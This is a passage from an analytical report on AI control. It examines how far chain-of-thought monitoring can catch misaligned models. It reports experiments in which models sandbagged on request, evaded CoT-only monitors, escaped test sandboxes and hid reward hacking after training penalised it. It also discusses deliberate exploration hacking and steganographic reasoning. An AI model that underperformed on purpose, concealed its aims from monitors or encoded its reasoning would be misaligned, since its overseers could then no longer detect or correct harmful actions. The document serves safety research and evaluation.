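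The results were less reassuring for the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which ranks its alerts and pages the security team only for those in the top rank. Astra had "some success" at staying out of the top rank. A developer could truthfully report any of these results as the rate of evasion, but the last is the most relevant to a safety case because only it shows what the staff would see.

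A third test used 40 coding tasks and 10 deliberately weak sandboxes (environments that limit what a model's tools can reach). Astra again got past CoT monitoring, mostly at low reasoning effort, but never got past a full-context monitor.

### Sandbagging on request

In all three of those experiments, the harmful act leaves evidence that a monitor can see. Sandbagging leaves much less, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model was trying, so the model's reasoning is nearly the only evidence.

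OpenAI told both models to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then took the questions that a model had answered correctly under normal conditions but wrongly under instruction, and measured recall, the share of them that a monitor flagged. One monitor read only the CoT and looked for sandbagging. Telling Astra about this monitor made little difference to recall, but telling it to evade the monitor brought recall below 11%. Under the same instruction, recall for Sol stayed near 100%. The test used 400 questions with three samples each, so a drop of 15.9 points is roughly 190 wrong answers, of which the monitor would have flagged about 20 at the recall measured when Astra was told to evade it.

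OpenAI repeated the test with Monorepo-Bench, an internal benchmark of 50 software tasks. The CoT-only monitor's recall on these tasks was zero when Astra was instructed to evade. OpenAI also ran the first layer of its production monitor, which reads the full trajectory, on both sets of tasks.

| What Astra did, and which monitor | Recall when not told of the monitor | Recall when told of it | Recall when told to evade |
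|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a decoy; CoT-only | 100% | substantially lower | lower still |
| Attacked a decoy; full-context | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sandbagged on questions; CoT-only, looking for sandbagging | baseline | similar to baseline | below 11% |
| Sandbagged on questions; full-context, production | close to 0% | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Sandbagged on software tasks; full-context, production | below 50% | below 50% | 2.1% |

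The decoy and sandbagging results fit the theory of the ideal monitor fairly well. Reasoning can add to recall only where honest models sometimes take the same action. Honest models don't attack storage systems, so the full-context monitor didn't need the CoT to catch those attacks. Honest models do get questions wrong, so detecting sandbagging depended almost entirely on the CoT, and Astra could write one that revealed almost nothing. On tasks like sandbagging, a plain instruction produced nearly the result that the theory predicts for a red team with complete freedom to write the CoT, so a developer would find it hard to claim any credit for reading Astra's reasoning.

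The fourth row is only weak evidence about concealment. The production monitor also missed nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on the questions, in every condition, although the specialised monitor caught almost all of it from Sol's CoT alone. The CoT therefore contained the evidence, but the production monitor didn't treat it as a violation. Better instructions to the monitor might fix that for Sol. They would help less with Astra, since the specialised monitor already had such instructions and still missed about nine cases in ten.

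OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But OpenAI also reports that Astra seems unable to hide reasoning that it needs. When the side task was a mathematics problem too hard to do without a CoT, a full-context monitor always detected it. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning.

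In a final experiment, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and asked them to be either more or less monitorable. Recall hardly changed for Sol. For Astra, it was lower when OpenAI asked for less monitorability than when it asked for more, though Astra seemed unable to become more monitorable than it was by default. Lowering monitorability is less worrying than raising it, because a model would have to raise its score to look safer in a test. But a model that can lower its monitorability on request could in principle behave normally in the test and lower it afterwards.

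### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it more often seemed to know it was being tested. Thezvi adds that monitors that see both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts, "for now".

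So the gap between CoT-only and full-context monitoring remained, but it is harder to rely on because GPT-6.2 Astra, as AISI's monitor, missed more violations when it also read the reasoning. A full-context monitor may have done well in OpenAI's sabotage tests more because it saw the actions than because it read the reasoning, and that result may not carry over to other monitors or other kinds of violation.

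Models' growing awareness of being evaluated affects every test of this kind. According to Exame, an OpenAI study of six models in November found that they wrote about suspecting an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions it analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that usually recognises tests can behave differently in them, and these figures include only the suspicions that models wrote down.

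### What a success or a failure proves

Instructed experiments are better evidence that a model can evade a monitor than that it cannot. If a model hides its sandbagging from a monitor after one instruction, it has the ability to do so, and a control case already assumes the hostile intention. Schulz's rule is that a single working prompt refutes the claim that a model cannot evade. Under that rule, the sandbagging result is enough to rule out a control case that relies on a CoT-only monitor to catch Astra sandbagging.

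A model that can follow a harmless rule, such as writing its reasoning in lower case, has shown that it can attend to the form of its reasoning while it solves a problem. That ability is probably necessary for keeping up a cover story, but it is certainly not sufficient. The 60.9% figure is best read as a warning that the direct tests are worth running, and in Astra's case those tests confirmed the warning.

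Failure is much harder to interpret. The prompting may have been too weak. The open-weight models that scored 3% and 8% later scored 37% and 49%, with no change to the models themselves. A prompt can also make the task harder than it would be for a real adversary, because the model may mention the instruction in its CoT, as Griffin and colleagues' models did.

Refusal can also be mistaken for inability. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, on escaping from simulated sandboxes under a monitor that read only its actions. 凤凰网 reports that the model refused in 64% of runs across all the sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the figure would have been about 16%, assuming the model refused about as often in that sandbox as elsewhere,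 and the new model would have looked much like the earlier ones. AISI excluded refusals, which is right for a control case because a hostile model wouldn't refuse to carry out its own plan.

Sol didn't sandbag on the software tasks even when OpenAI told it to, so there was nothing for a monitor to catch and OpenAI reports no recall. Sol may have been unwilling to sandbag, or it may have been unable to do deliberately bad work on that kind of task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a control case.

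The remaining possibility is that a model fails deliberately. A controllability test measures a capability, so a model that wanted to hide from its developers how well it can control its reasoning could break the rule on purpose. Until recently, one could argue that such a model's CoT would reveal this. That argument no longer holds, at least for models like Astra, because Astra underperformed on request without its CoT revealing it. There is no evidence that any model has failed CoT-Control on purpose, and the many CoTs in which models notice their own slips look like honest failures. But as models get better at controlling their reasoning, a low score becomes weaker evidence that they can't.

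### Why the March scores set no limit

A developer who read the March results could easily have taken 15.4%, or 36.1%, as roughly the most that reasoning models could do. Six months later Astra scored 60.9%. (GPT-5.4's 0.3% isn't a fair starting point for the comparison, since 10,000 characters is around 2,500 tokens, and longer CoTs are harder to control.)

Part of the answer is that the scores were lower bounds even for the models that OpenAI tested, and those 13 models included none from Google. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its CoT, higher than all current models as of October, and that nobody knew because CoT-Control didn't exist when the model came out. This is a web forum comment, so it deserves only modest weight. If he is right, the March range didn't cover at least one model that was already available then.

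Tests of earlier models reveal little about later ones without an assumption about the trend. In March the trend looked favourable. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced it, and so did more reinforcement learning in the one small open-weight model that OpenAI followed through training. Developers were increasing both reasoning length and reinforcement learning, so it was reasonable to expect controllability scores to stay low. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that both reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability.

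Small percentages also make growth hard to see. At equal lengths, GPT-5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7%, 16.1% and 60.9%. Their odds of success (successes per failure) were about 0.017, 0.19 and 1.56, an elevenfold increase followed by an eightfold one. Three models are too few to establish a curve, but a developer who considered Sol's 16.1% still low would have missed that the larger of the two proportional increases had already happened.

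## Experiments and accidents in which training changed the reasoning

When testers instruct a model to do a task, they can mistake refusal or deliberate failure for inability, and better prompts only partly fix this. Testers who can change the model's weights can instead fine-tune it, training the finished model further towards a narrow goal. Developers have also accidentally applied training pressure to their models' written reasoning, so a control case that relies on that reasoning has to address whether the model learned anything from the pressure.

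### Fine-tuning as a test

In supervised fine-tuning, testers collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the model's weights to make that behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. A red team would reward attempts that complete the side task without the monitor flagging them.

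Neither method relies on the model's willingness to comply as much as a prompt does, because a refusal scores nothing and training therefore makes refusals rarer. Training can also change behaviour that prompts don't. For example, Qwen3-32B's habit of opening with "Okay" is shallow enough that it would probably disappear early in a training run.

RL has another advantage when the monitor reads the CoT, because the model produces its own reasoning, which has to be good enough to complete the side task. With supervised examples, somebody has to write the reasoning, and the model may learn to imitate its tone without learning to reason that way. The reasoning from RL comes close to what a control evaluation needs, but the training leaves the model slightly different from the one the company plans to deploy.

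### What success implies for a model without the training

With enough training, a model can learn to get past a CoT monitor. This is probably true of most capable models, so it reveals little about whether a model without such training is dangerous. The amount of training required is more informative. If a model needs only a little, it could nearly evade the monitor already, but if it needs a lot, the result is evidence about the training rather than the model's existing ability.

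A deployed model can't put itself through the training, since its weights stay fixed while it works. The trained model's success therefore counts against the original only if the original's ordinary training exerted comparable pressure, or if a prompt can bring out the same behaviour without changing the weights. Testers can check for such prompts directly, and if one works, the model has the ability under Schulz's rule for control cases. It is much harder to check whether ordinary training exerted comparable pressure.

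Using the trained model's results anyway errs in the safe direction, provided that the training worked.

### When the training fails

A failed training run is more dangerous to a safety case, because a developer may take it as proof that the model can't conceal its aim. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In a common method called GRPO, which Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used for their experiments, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and attempt $i$ gets the weight

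$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If every attempt in the group fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose that a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has a 0.6% chance of containing a success, so about six groups in a thousand teach the model anything.

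A model that held back on purpose could make that zero. Schulz calls this exploration hacking and notes that no experiments had validated the proposed remedies when he wrote. A model that holds back shows the same flat training curve as a model that lacks the ability. Testers can get training started with some supervised examples, but then they have supplied part of the skill themselves.

The trained model may also have learned to exploit a quirk of the one monitor it practised against. This is a severe test of the monitor that the company really uses, but the result may be very weak evidence about the monitor that replaces it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains models for the opposite purpose, to be easier to monitor. It scores each of its three models with three different monitors, before and after training, a precaution that red teams could copy.

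### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the clearest case of unintended pressure. During a training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related vocabulary in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model made without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

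If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore overstates the loss, since the model still mentioned most of its hacks, apparently in fewer words. But for a monitor that can catch only the hacks a model mentions, the best possible recall would have fallen from 89% to 64% while the hacking got worse.

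In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though the comparison rests on only two runs. Nobody had told the penalized model to hide anything, and it had no monitor to defeat. It learned to leave out one kind of statement because those statements lowered its reward. A control case would need to establish whether a model trained this way would also leave out other kinds, such as a plan to copy its own weights, and the figures don't address this.

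### OpenAI's accidental grading

In some of its RL runs, OpenAI accidentally let the graders (language models that read a transcript and score it) see the CoT of the model being trained. It discovered this when it ran a new automated detection system over past runs. The affected models included released ones, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company's account, reports no clear reduction in monitorability but adds that OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

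Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research, RL exposed the CoT in 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. (The damage to Anthropic's own safety argument was limited, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out, because its risk report didn't rely much on CoT monitorability.)

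Redwood Research also reviewed a draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence ruled out the plausible and worrying possibility that seeing the CoT had a huge, easily measured effect.

OpenAI compared graders that saw the CoT with graders that didn't, and found that they disagreed about as often as two CoT-blind graders with slightly different prompts. Redwood Research argues that two such graders might easily disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could miss a small effect, such as an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the CoT.

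That matters most for things a model rarely writes. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal in one transcript in a thousand, and the grader gives each of those transcripts the lowest score. The CoT changes only 0.1% of the scores, far too few for the comparison to detect, but every mention of the goal lowers the model's reward. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed statements about seeking power, or something similarly concerning, at perhaps 3%. The public evidence didn't rule this scenario out, though OpenAI's staff might already have been able to do so by reading enough transcripts.

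Even then, the reviewer expected the CoT to reveal most attempts at a damaging action. The training would do more to weaken a trustworthiness case, since developers would have missed evidence that the model had bad goals. The model might look well behaved in testing because training had stopped it from writing about those goals. It would weaken a control case less, because a control case already assumes the model has bad goals, but the case would still have to allow for harmful actions that the model can take without writing about them.

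### Which rewards do the damage

Google's penalty and OpenAI's graders both made reward depend on a model's reasoning, but the results were very different. The damage seems to depend on whether the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the final result. Suppose a coding agent gains reward when its program passes the tests and loses reward when its reasoning mentions cheating. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, training encourages the agent to cheat without mentioning it. A reward for writing the reasoning in capitals creates no such conflict, since the agent can plan its cheating in capitals. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even help, because sound steps also lead to better answers.

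In 2026, researchers tested the prediction that conflicting rewards make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. They trained models on different pairs of rewards in two tasks, planting flaws in code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. The prediction is useful because a developer can make it before training starts. However, it assumes that the chain of thought reveals the model's reasoning to begin with, and two tasks are limited evidence for a rule about frontier training.

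Google's penalty fits the conflicting case well, because taking shortcuts raised one reward and mentioning them lowered the other. The scores from OpenAI's graders seem to have depended little on the CoT, so there may have been hardly any pressure on the CoT that could conflict with another reward.

In the same experiments, conflicting rewards were considerably harder to optimise than the others. A red team usually creates this kind of conflict when it trains a model to complete a harmful task without alerting a CoT monitor. It should therefore expect slow progress, and a short training run that fails is weak evidence that the model can't learn the skill.

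### Reinforcement learning that never scores the reasoning

Training can change the CoT even when graders never see it. Xiong and colleagues followed two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through 800 steps of RL that rewarded only correct answers and proper format. They measured monitorability by adding hints to the questions and checking whether a monitor could tell from the CoT that a hint had changed the answer. The score is the share of such cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that managed 80% and 90% would score 0.72.

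Monitorability usually rose early and then levelled off, by amounts that depended on the training data:

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

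The contrast between the columns is probably somewhat exaggerated. The early gain is the highest point reached in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that peak, so a chance high measurement early on raises the early gain and lowers the later one. The differences between the rows are harder to dismiss. Training the larger model on science alone made it significantly less monitorable on code and on a sandbagging test. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following data after general training raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57.

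These gains do little to support a control case. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. If a model's answers don't depend more on its CoT, the model is still as able as before to act without revealing itself there. Better task performance didn't reliably improve monitorability either, and scores were consistently lower on harder test questions.

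An ordinary training setting can also cause a model's reasoning to stop matching its actions. UK AISI told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so during RL. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. That model learned to hack, but its CoT didn't match what it did. A model trained without the penalty also hacked, and its CoT reflected this. The penalty probably kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which didn't talk about hacking, while the reward was strong enough to change the actions. This was a small follow-up study, and the comparison is based on two runs.

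In its review, Redwood Research lists two other ways training can change a model's reasoning. Rewards on a model's outputs can spill over into its reasoning, so a model that learns to sound harmless to users may start to sound harmless in its reasoning too. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, and a new model may learn to leave out the same things the older ones did. Redwood considers it very plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on preventing it.

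### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers might also use training to make a degraded CoT more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on whose CoTs had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose CoTs had not been degraded.

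This supports only limited conclusions in a control case. The method rewards information about the output, and some of that information may have no bearing on whether the output is harmful, as earlier work by Anwar and colleagues showed. A model might also learn to write informative reasoning by default but remain able to conceal its aim when it has a reason to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges this danger and says that no training objective can guarantee against it. Leaving the monitor out of training helps, because the model then has no particular monitor to learn to evade. A developer who used the method would still need to red-team the model afterwards and base the control case on that result.

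### Opposite findings on controllability

The evidence on controllability seems to conflict. The Decoder reports that in the CoT-Control study of March 2026, RL on problems with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Pachocki found in November that RL can also increase it. Both results can be true, but it is unclear which effect a developer should expect.

The two studies looked at very different models. CoT-Control followed a small open-weight model through training, while the November study, according to Inc. Russia, examined OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A frontier model's RL covers far more than problems with checkable answers. Xiong and colleagues found that the mix of data can change the direction of an effect on monitorability. The same may well be true of controllability, but nobody has shown that the data mix explains the difference between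 these two studies' results.

Habit could account for part of the March result. If RL makes responses less varied, it should also strengthen the fixed openings that cause many failures at the first word. RL would then have lowered the score without removing much of the underlying ability, and later training on more varied instructions could raise the score again. The longer reasoning that RL often produces may also have contributed, but length can't explain the later rise from Sol to Astra, which OpenAI measured at similar lengths.

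The November result is the safer basis for a worst-case estimate, because it concerns the kind of model that companies deploy and because a developer who wrongly expects controllability to fall will become less cautious too soon. Pachocki also found that models can do more without a CoT after some changes to their architecture, or when their base model predicts text better, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent.

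Controllability is only a proxy for the ability to evade monitors. Inc. Russia reports that the more controllable models in the November study were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. GPT-6 Astra, however, was both more controllable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at evading CoT-only monitors. The two models differ in many other ways, so Astra's better evasion may have had a different cause. A fall in controllability during RL would also be weak evidence that a model had become easier to catch.

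### Comparing test pressure with training pressure

Schulz left open how to compare the training in a test with the pressure of a model's ordinary training. Redwood Research's review contains a rough attempt at the arithmetic for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It guesses that the whole RL run used about ten trillion tokens, assumes that 1.5% of them came from transcripts with a visible CoT, and allows for the CoT changing 1% of those scores:

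$$10^{13}\times 0.015\times 0.01=1.5\times 10^{9}\ \text{tokens}$$

On these assumptions, the accident was equivalent to up to 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the reward depended entirely on the CoT. At 10,000 tokens per transcript, an experiment would need 150,000 transcripts to match that upper limit. According to the review, this is probably more RL than almost any published experiment on the subject has used, and on a more capable model. If the CoT changed only 0.1% of the scores, which the evidence also allows, both figures would be a tenth as large.

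The calculation assumes that weak pressure over many transcripts has the same effect as strong pressure over proportionally fewer. The reviewer expected this to hold for simple forms of RL with small updates and knew of no strong evidence against it, but noted that the companies' RL teams probably know much more.

A company could replace the 1% with a measurement. Redwood Research suggests scoring the same transcripts with and without the CoT, then dividing the average difference by the normal spread of rewards during training. The company would also need to know how quickly the property it cares about changes under pressure. OpenAI ran several experiments of this kind, and all but one applied pressure to the CoT in more samples than the training of any affected released model had. OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the CoT sounded. A model's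 willingness to mention bad intentions might change faster or slower than those properties, so the review recommends testing such properties directly.

Pressure that reaches the CoT indirectly is harder to tally. A model trained on its predecessor's outputs may inherit the effects of grading even if its own records contain no graded reasoning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) could be a starting point. It provides a mathematical framework, verified across several RL set-ups, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Using it here would mean treating "leaves its aim out of the CoT" as the trait, and omissions are difficult to count.

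Even a complete account of the pressure would miss some ways to acquire the skill, because fiction, role-play or better instruction-following might teach a model to keep up a cover story even if no reward ever affected its CoT. The comparison can therefore support a claim that training didn't teach the model to conceal its aim, but the company still needs to test directly whether the finished model can do it. Outsiders also can't easily check the comparison, because companies treat the scale of their RL as commercially sensitive.

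## Tests for reasoning hidden in code or ordinary text

The strongest reason to trust a CoT is that a model has to write down the intermediate results of a long task. Encoded reasoning would undermine this reason, because the model would still use its CoT to think but a reader couldn't tell what it was thinking. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that existing approaches to CoT monitoring implicitly assume that outsiders can understand the reasoning.

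### Three forms of encoded reasoning

Schulz divides encoded reasoning into three forms according to what a reader would notice. In *linguistic drift*, the model develops its own language or way of expressing things. The CoT would look like a page in an unknown foreign language, with familiar characters and perhaps word-like pieces. OpenAI's o3 model is a mild precedent, since its CoT used ordinary terms so oddly that evaluators sometimes struggled to interpret it.

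In *steganography*, the model hides one line of reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. The CoT would read like sensible work on the assigned task. In *alien reasoning*, the model writes plain language but reasons with concepts that no human has. Schulz compares the reader to a layperson who looks at a proof in very abstract mathematics and knows the words but not how they connect.

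Schulz distinguishes the forms by asking whether readers can tell that they are missing something, and whether they would understand the reasoning if the model spelled it out as clearly as possible. Both answers are yes for linguistic drift. With steganography, readers don't notice that they are missing anything, and with alien reasoning, they wouldn't understand even the clearest explanation. He believes the list is exhaustive but allows for mixtures, such as alien reasoning disguised as ordinary text.

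Strange text in a chain of thought counts as encoded reasoning only if it helps the model, so if deleting the strange parts leaves performance unchanged, they were noise. Steganography hides reasoning in text that looks ordinary, so there are no strange parts to delete. Testers can instead have another model paraphrase the chain of thought and see whether performance drops. If it does, the exact wording probably helped the model.

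### Why steganography matters most for the worst case

A model that could use steganography freely would come close to the theory's unrestricted attacker, even on tasks that need long reasoning. The thoughts that a harmful task requires may differ from anything an honest model would write, and the monitor can exploit that difference if the reasoning is visible. With steganography, the model could hide those thoughts in text that looks like honest reasoning. The monitor's gain from reading the CoT would then shrink towards zero, whether the task took 100 tokens of thought or 30,000. Showing that the model needs its CoT wouldn't help the developer, because the CoT would contain the necessary thoughts in a form the monitor couldn't detect.

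Linguistic drift and alien reasoning are less dangerous because a monitor can flag whatever it can't read, but this works only while honest models write readably. The company with 10,000 honest jobs a day has room for 100 false alarms. If 50 honest jobs contain an unreadable passage, the monitor can flag them all and use only half its allowance. If 500 do, it can flag only a fifth of them, and it will catch only about a fifth of the hostile jobs whose sole suspicious feature is an unreadable passage. Drift in honest models therefore makes a hostile model harder to catch, even if it doesn't disguise its reasoning.

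Schulz expects a model that deliberately encodes its reasoning to start with linguistic drift, because steganography also requires the text to make sense as something else. Training could push a model towards either form without the model intending it, for example by rewarding short reasoning.

### How readable Astra's reasoning is

AISI examined the legibility of GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning before release, and OpenAI published the findings in the system card. Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI could generally understand it but found more unclear phrases. It expects that some, but not all, of these would make sense to a reader who knew the context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules.

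This is a step toward linguistic drift in Schulz's sense, but it falls well short of it. AISI looked only at single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that Astra may reason less legibly in the later turns of a long job. That evidence matters more than the reassuring result for single exchanges, because control evaluations are mostly about long jobs.

Outside users see summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the raw text. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. If that also happens in deployment, an outside monitor that relies on the summaries will often have only the actions to judge.

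### OpenAI's hidden mathematics test

Readable reasoning doesn't rule out steganography, which would look readable too. OpenAI tested for it by giving Astra and Sol software tasks from the Expert-SWE benchmark and adding an unrelated mathematics problem to each task. The model had to solve the problem and hide the numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. OpenAI used only problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, so that it would need to write its reasoning down. The monitor checked the CoT and the actions separately, because a model might do the calculation with a tool instead of in its reasoning.

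Neither model solved a problem without the monitor detecting it. Sol almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor looking for reasoning about any "irrelevant math task" detected it every time.

Sol's failures are hard to interpret. Sol may have been unable to do the reasoning while trying to hide it, which would be good news for CoT monitoring. But it may also have handled two tasks at once poorly, or put little effort into the second task.

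Astra's result is more informative, partly because the mathematics problems were hard. In one CoT-Control example, OpenAI asked which official was known by a certain nickname and told the model to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Astra could probably recall the name without reasoning, in which case the text about the desk didn't help it answer, even though the response looks like steganography. That explanation is unlikely for the mathematics problems, because Astra couldn't simply recall the answers.

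The full-context monitor achieved the perfect detection rate, but it could also catch Astra doing the calculation in a tool call, so the result doesn't prove that the CoT alone would have been enough to catch Astra. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of solved problems. With no misses in 100 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.3% would take about 1,000 cases with no misses.

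### Necessary reasoning that isn't incriminating

OpenAI inferred from this test that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can complete without a CoT. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a harmful task may require written reasoning without any of it having to be incriminating. The thieving bookkeeper may need notes to work out exchange rates and payment dates, but an honest bookkeeper would write down the same figures, so the thief's notes need not incriminate him if they omit whose account the money is going to.

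The mathematics test supports the claim that when Astra has to write something down, a reader can see what it is about, but this doesn't answer the objection. OpenAI's conclusion also requires the reader to recognise that the reasoning serves a harmful purpose. In the test this was automatic, because any mathematics unrelated to the software task counted as a violation, and honest agents rarely do unrelated mathematics during a software job. An agent that sabotages a monitoring service has to reason about configuration files and permissions, which honest agents also do routinely. Anwar and colleagues' information-theoretic analysis covers this case, in which the CoT contains plenty of information about the output but none about whether the output is harmful.

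Some of OpenAI's other results support Mowshowitz. In the sabotage tests with step-by-step guidance, the runs in which Astra completed the side task and evaded the CoT-only monitor had longer CoTs on average when OpenAI allowed more reasoning. Astra could therefore write more without alerting the monitor. This is only modest support, because the guidance supplied the plan and the extra text may have been about the main task.

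Tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything provide similar evidence. In two of these, one on destructive actions and one on whether a patient's opinion sways medical answers, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when their CoTs were equally long. OpenAI's changes to the situation influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its CoT seemed independent of those changes. AISI likewise reports that models which cheated on its tests often didn't reason about the cheating in their CoT. Both findings show that a model can act on something that never appears in its CoT, though neither shows deliberate concealment.

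The sandbox test gives OpenAI some support. Astra evaded the CoT monitor less often at higher reasoning effort, and OpenAI's explanation is that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to mention the side task by mistake. If so, a hostile model is more likely to be caught on long tasks, even when they require no incriminating thoughts. But this protection depends on the model's imperfect self-control, which may improve in later models. The mathematics test was meant to show a more reliable protection.

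If Mowshowitz is right, only the incriminating part of the reasoning has to be short enough for the model to leave unwritten, however long the rest of the task is. That part could already be substantial. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests that Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks of around 15 to 40 minutes without writing any reasoning. Some harmful plans would still be too complicated to leave unwritten. For example, the model might need several pages to work out how a series of small changes would together disable a safeguard, and an honest agent would have no reason to write those pages.

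A better test would use harmful side tasks that Astra can't do without a CoT but that are on the same subject as the main task. Testers would also need to have honest agents do similar work, to measure how many false alarms come with catching the hostile ones.

### Monitors that know what to look for

OpenAI told its monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics. This is reasonable for testing whether Astra can disguise its reasoning at all, because a monitor with vague instructions might miss reasoning that is in plain view. If Astra had evaded a monitor that was told what to look for, that would have been strong evidence of steganography.

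A deployed monitor has no information about which harmful aim to look for, or whether there is one, so its recall will probably be lower. The difference can be large. On the multiple-choice questions, the specialised monitor nearly always caught Sol's sandbagging, while the production monitor nearly always missed it. A developer therefore can't use the perfect score from the mathematics test as the deployed monitor's recall in a control case.

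### Models that fail to hide their reasoning

Other researchers have also found that models have trouble hiding reasoning when a prompt tells them to. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on puzzles and arithmetic problems that they could usually solve with an open CoT but not without one. The models had to solve each problem covertly while answering an unrelated question, and the prompt explained how to hide the reasoning. A success counted only if the monitor noticed nothing and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote meaningless filler first. The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and problem type, and usually zero.

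The hidden reasoning helped little compared with filler. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem in the filler condition that it solved in the covert condition, plus 128 more.

Models can hide a message they already have much more easily than they can reason in hidden text. In one of Karpov's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 hid short sequences of single digits perfectly. In a separate OpenAI test, Astra and Sol both concealed confidential figures in a document, Sol more subtly. Neither result shows that a model can use hidden text to work out the numbers it hides.

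Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, measured this difference by training models on both skills. When supervised fine-tuning did teach a model to reason covertly, it took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as teaching it to hide a given message. For several combinations of model and task, the model didn't learn to reason covertly within the training budget. The models also readily learned to reason in an illegible format when they didn't have to make it look innocent, so the difficulty seems to lie in reasoning, encoding the reasoning and making the text look innocent all at once. This is reassuring, because a developer who saw evidence of each skill separately could easily assume that models can combine them.

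But on one cover task, chosen because it made hiding information unusually easy, models learned to reason covertly through prompting, RL and supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do so with just instructions and examples. It got 92% of the hidden problems right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any reasoning and 50% for guessing. Each problem only required tracking a value with two possible states over 24 steps, which is far simpler than planning an attack.

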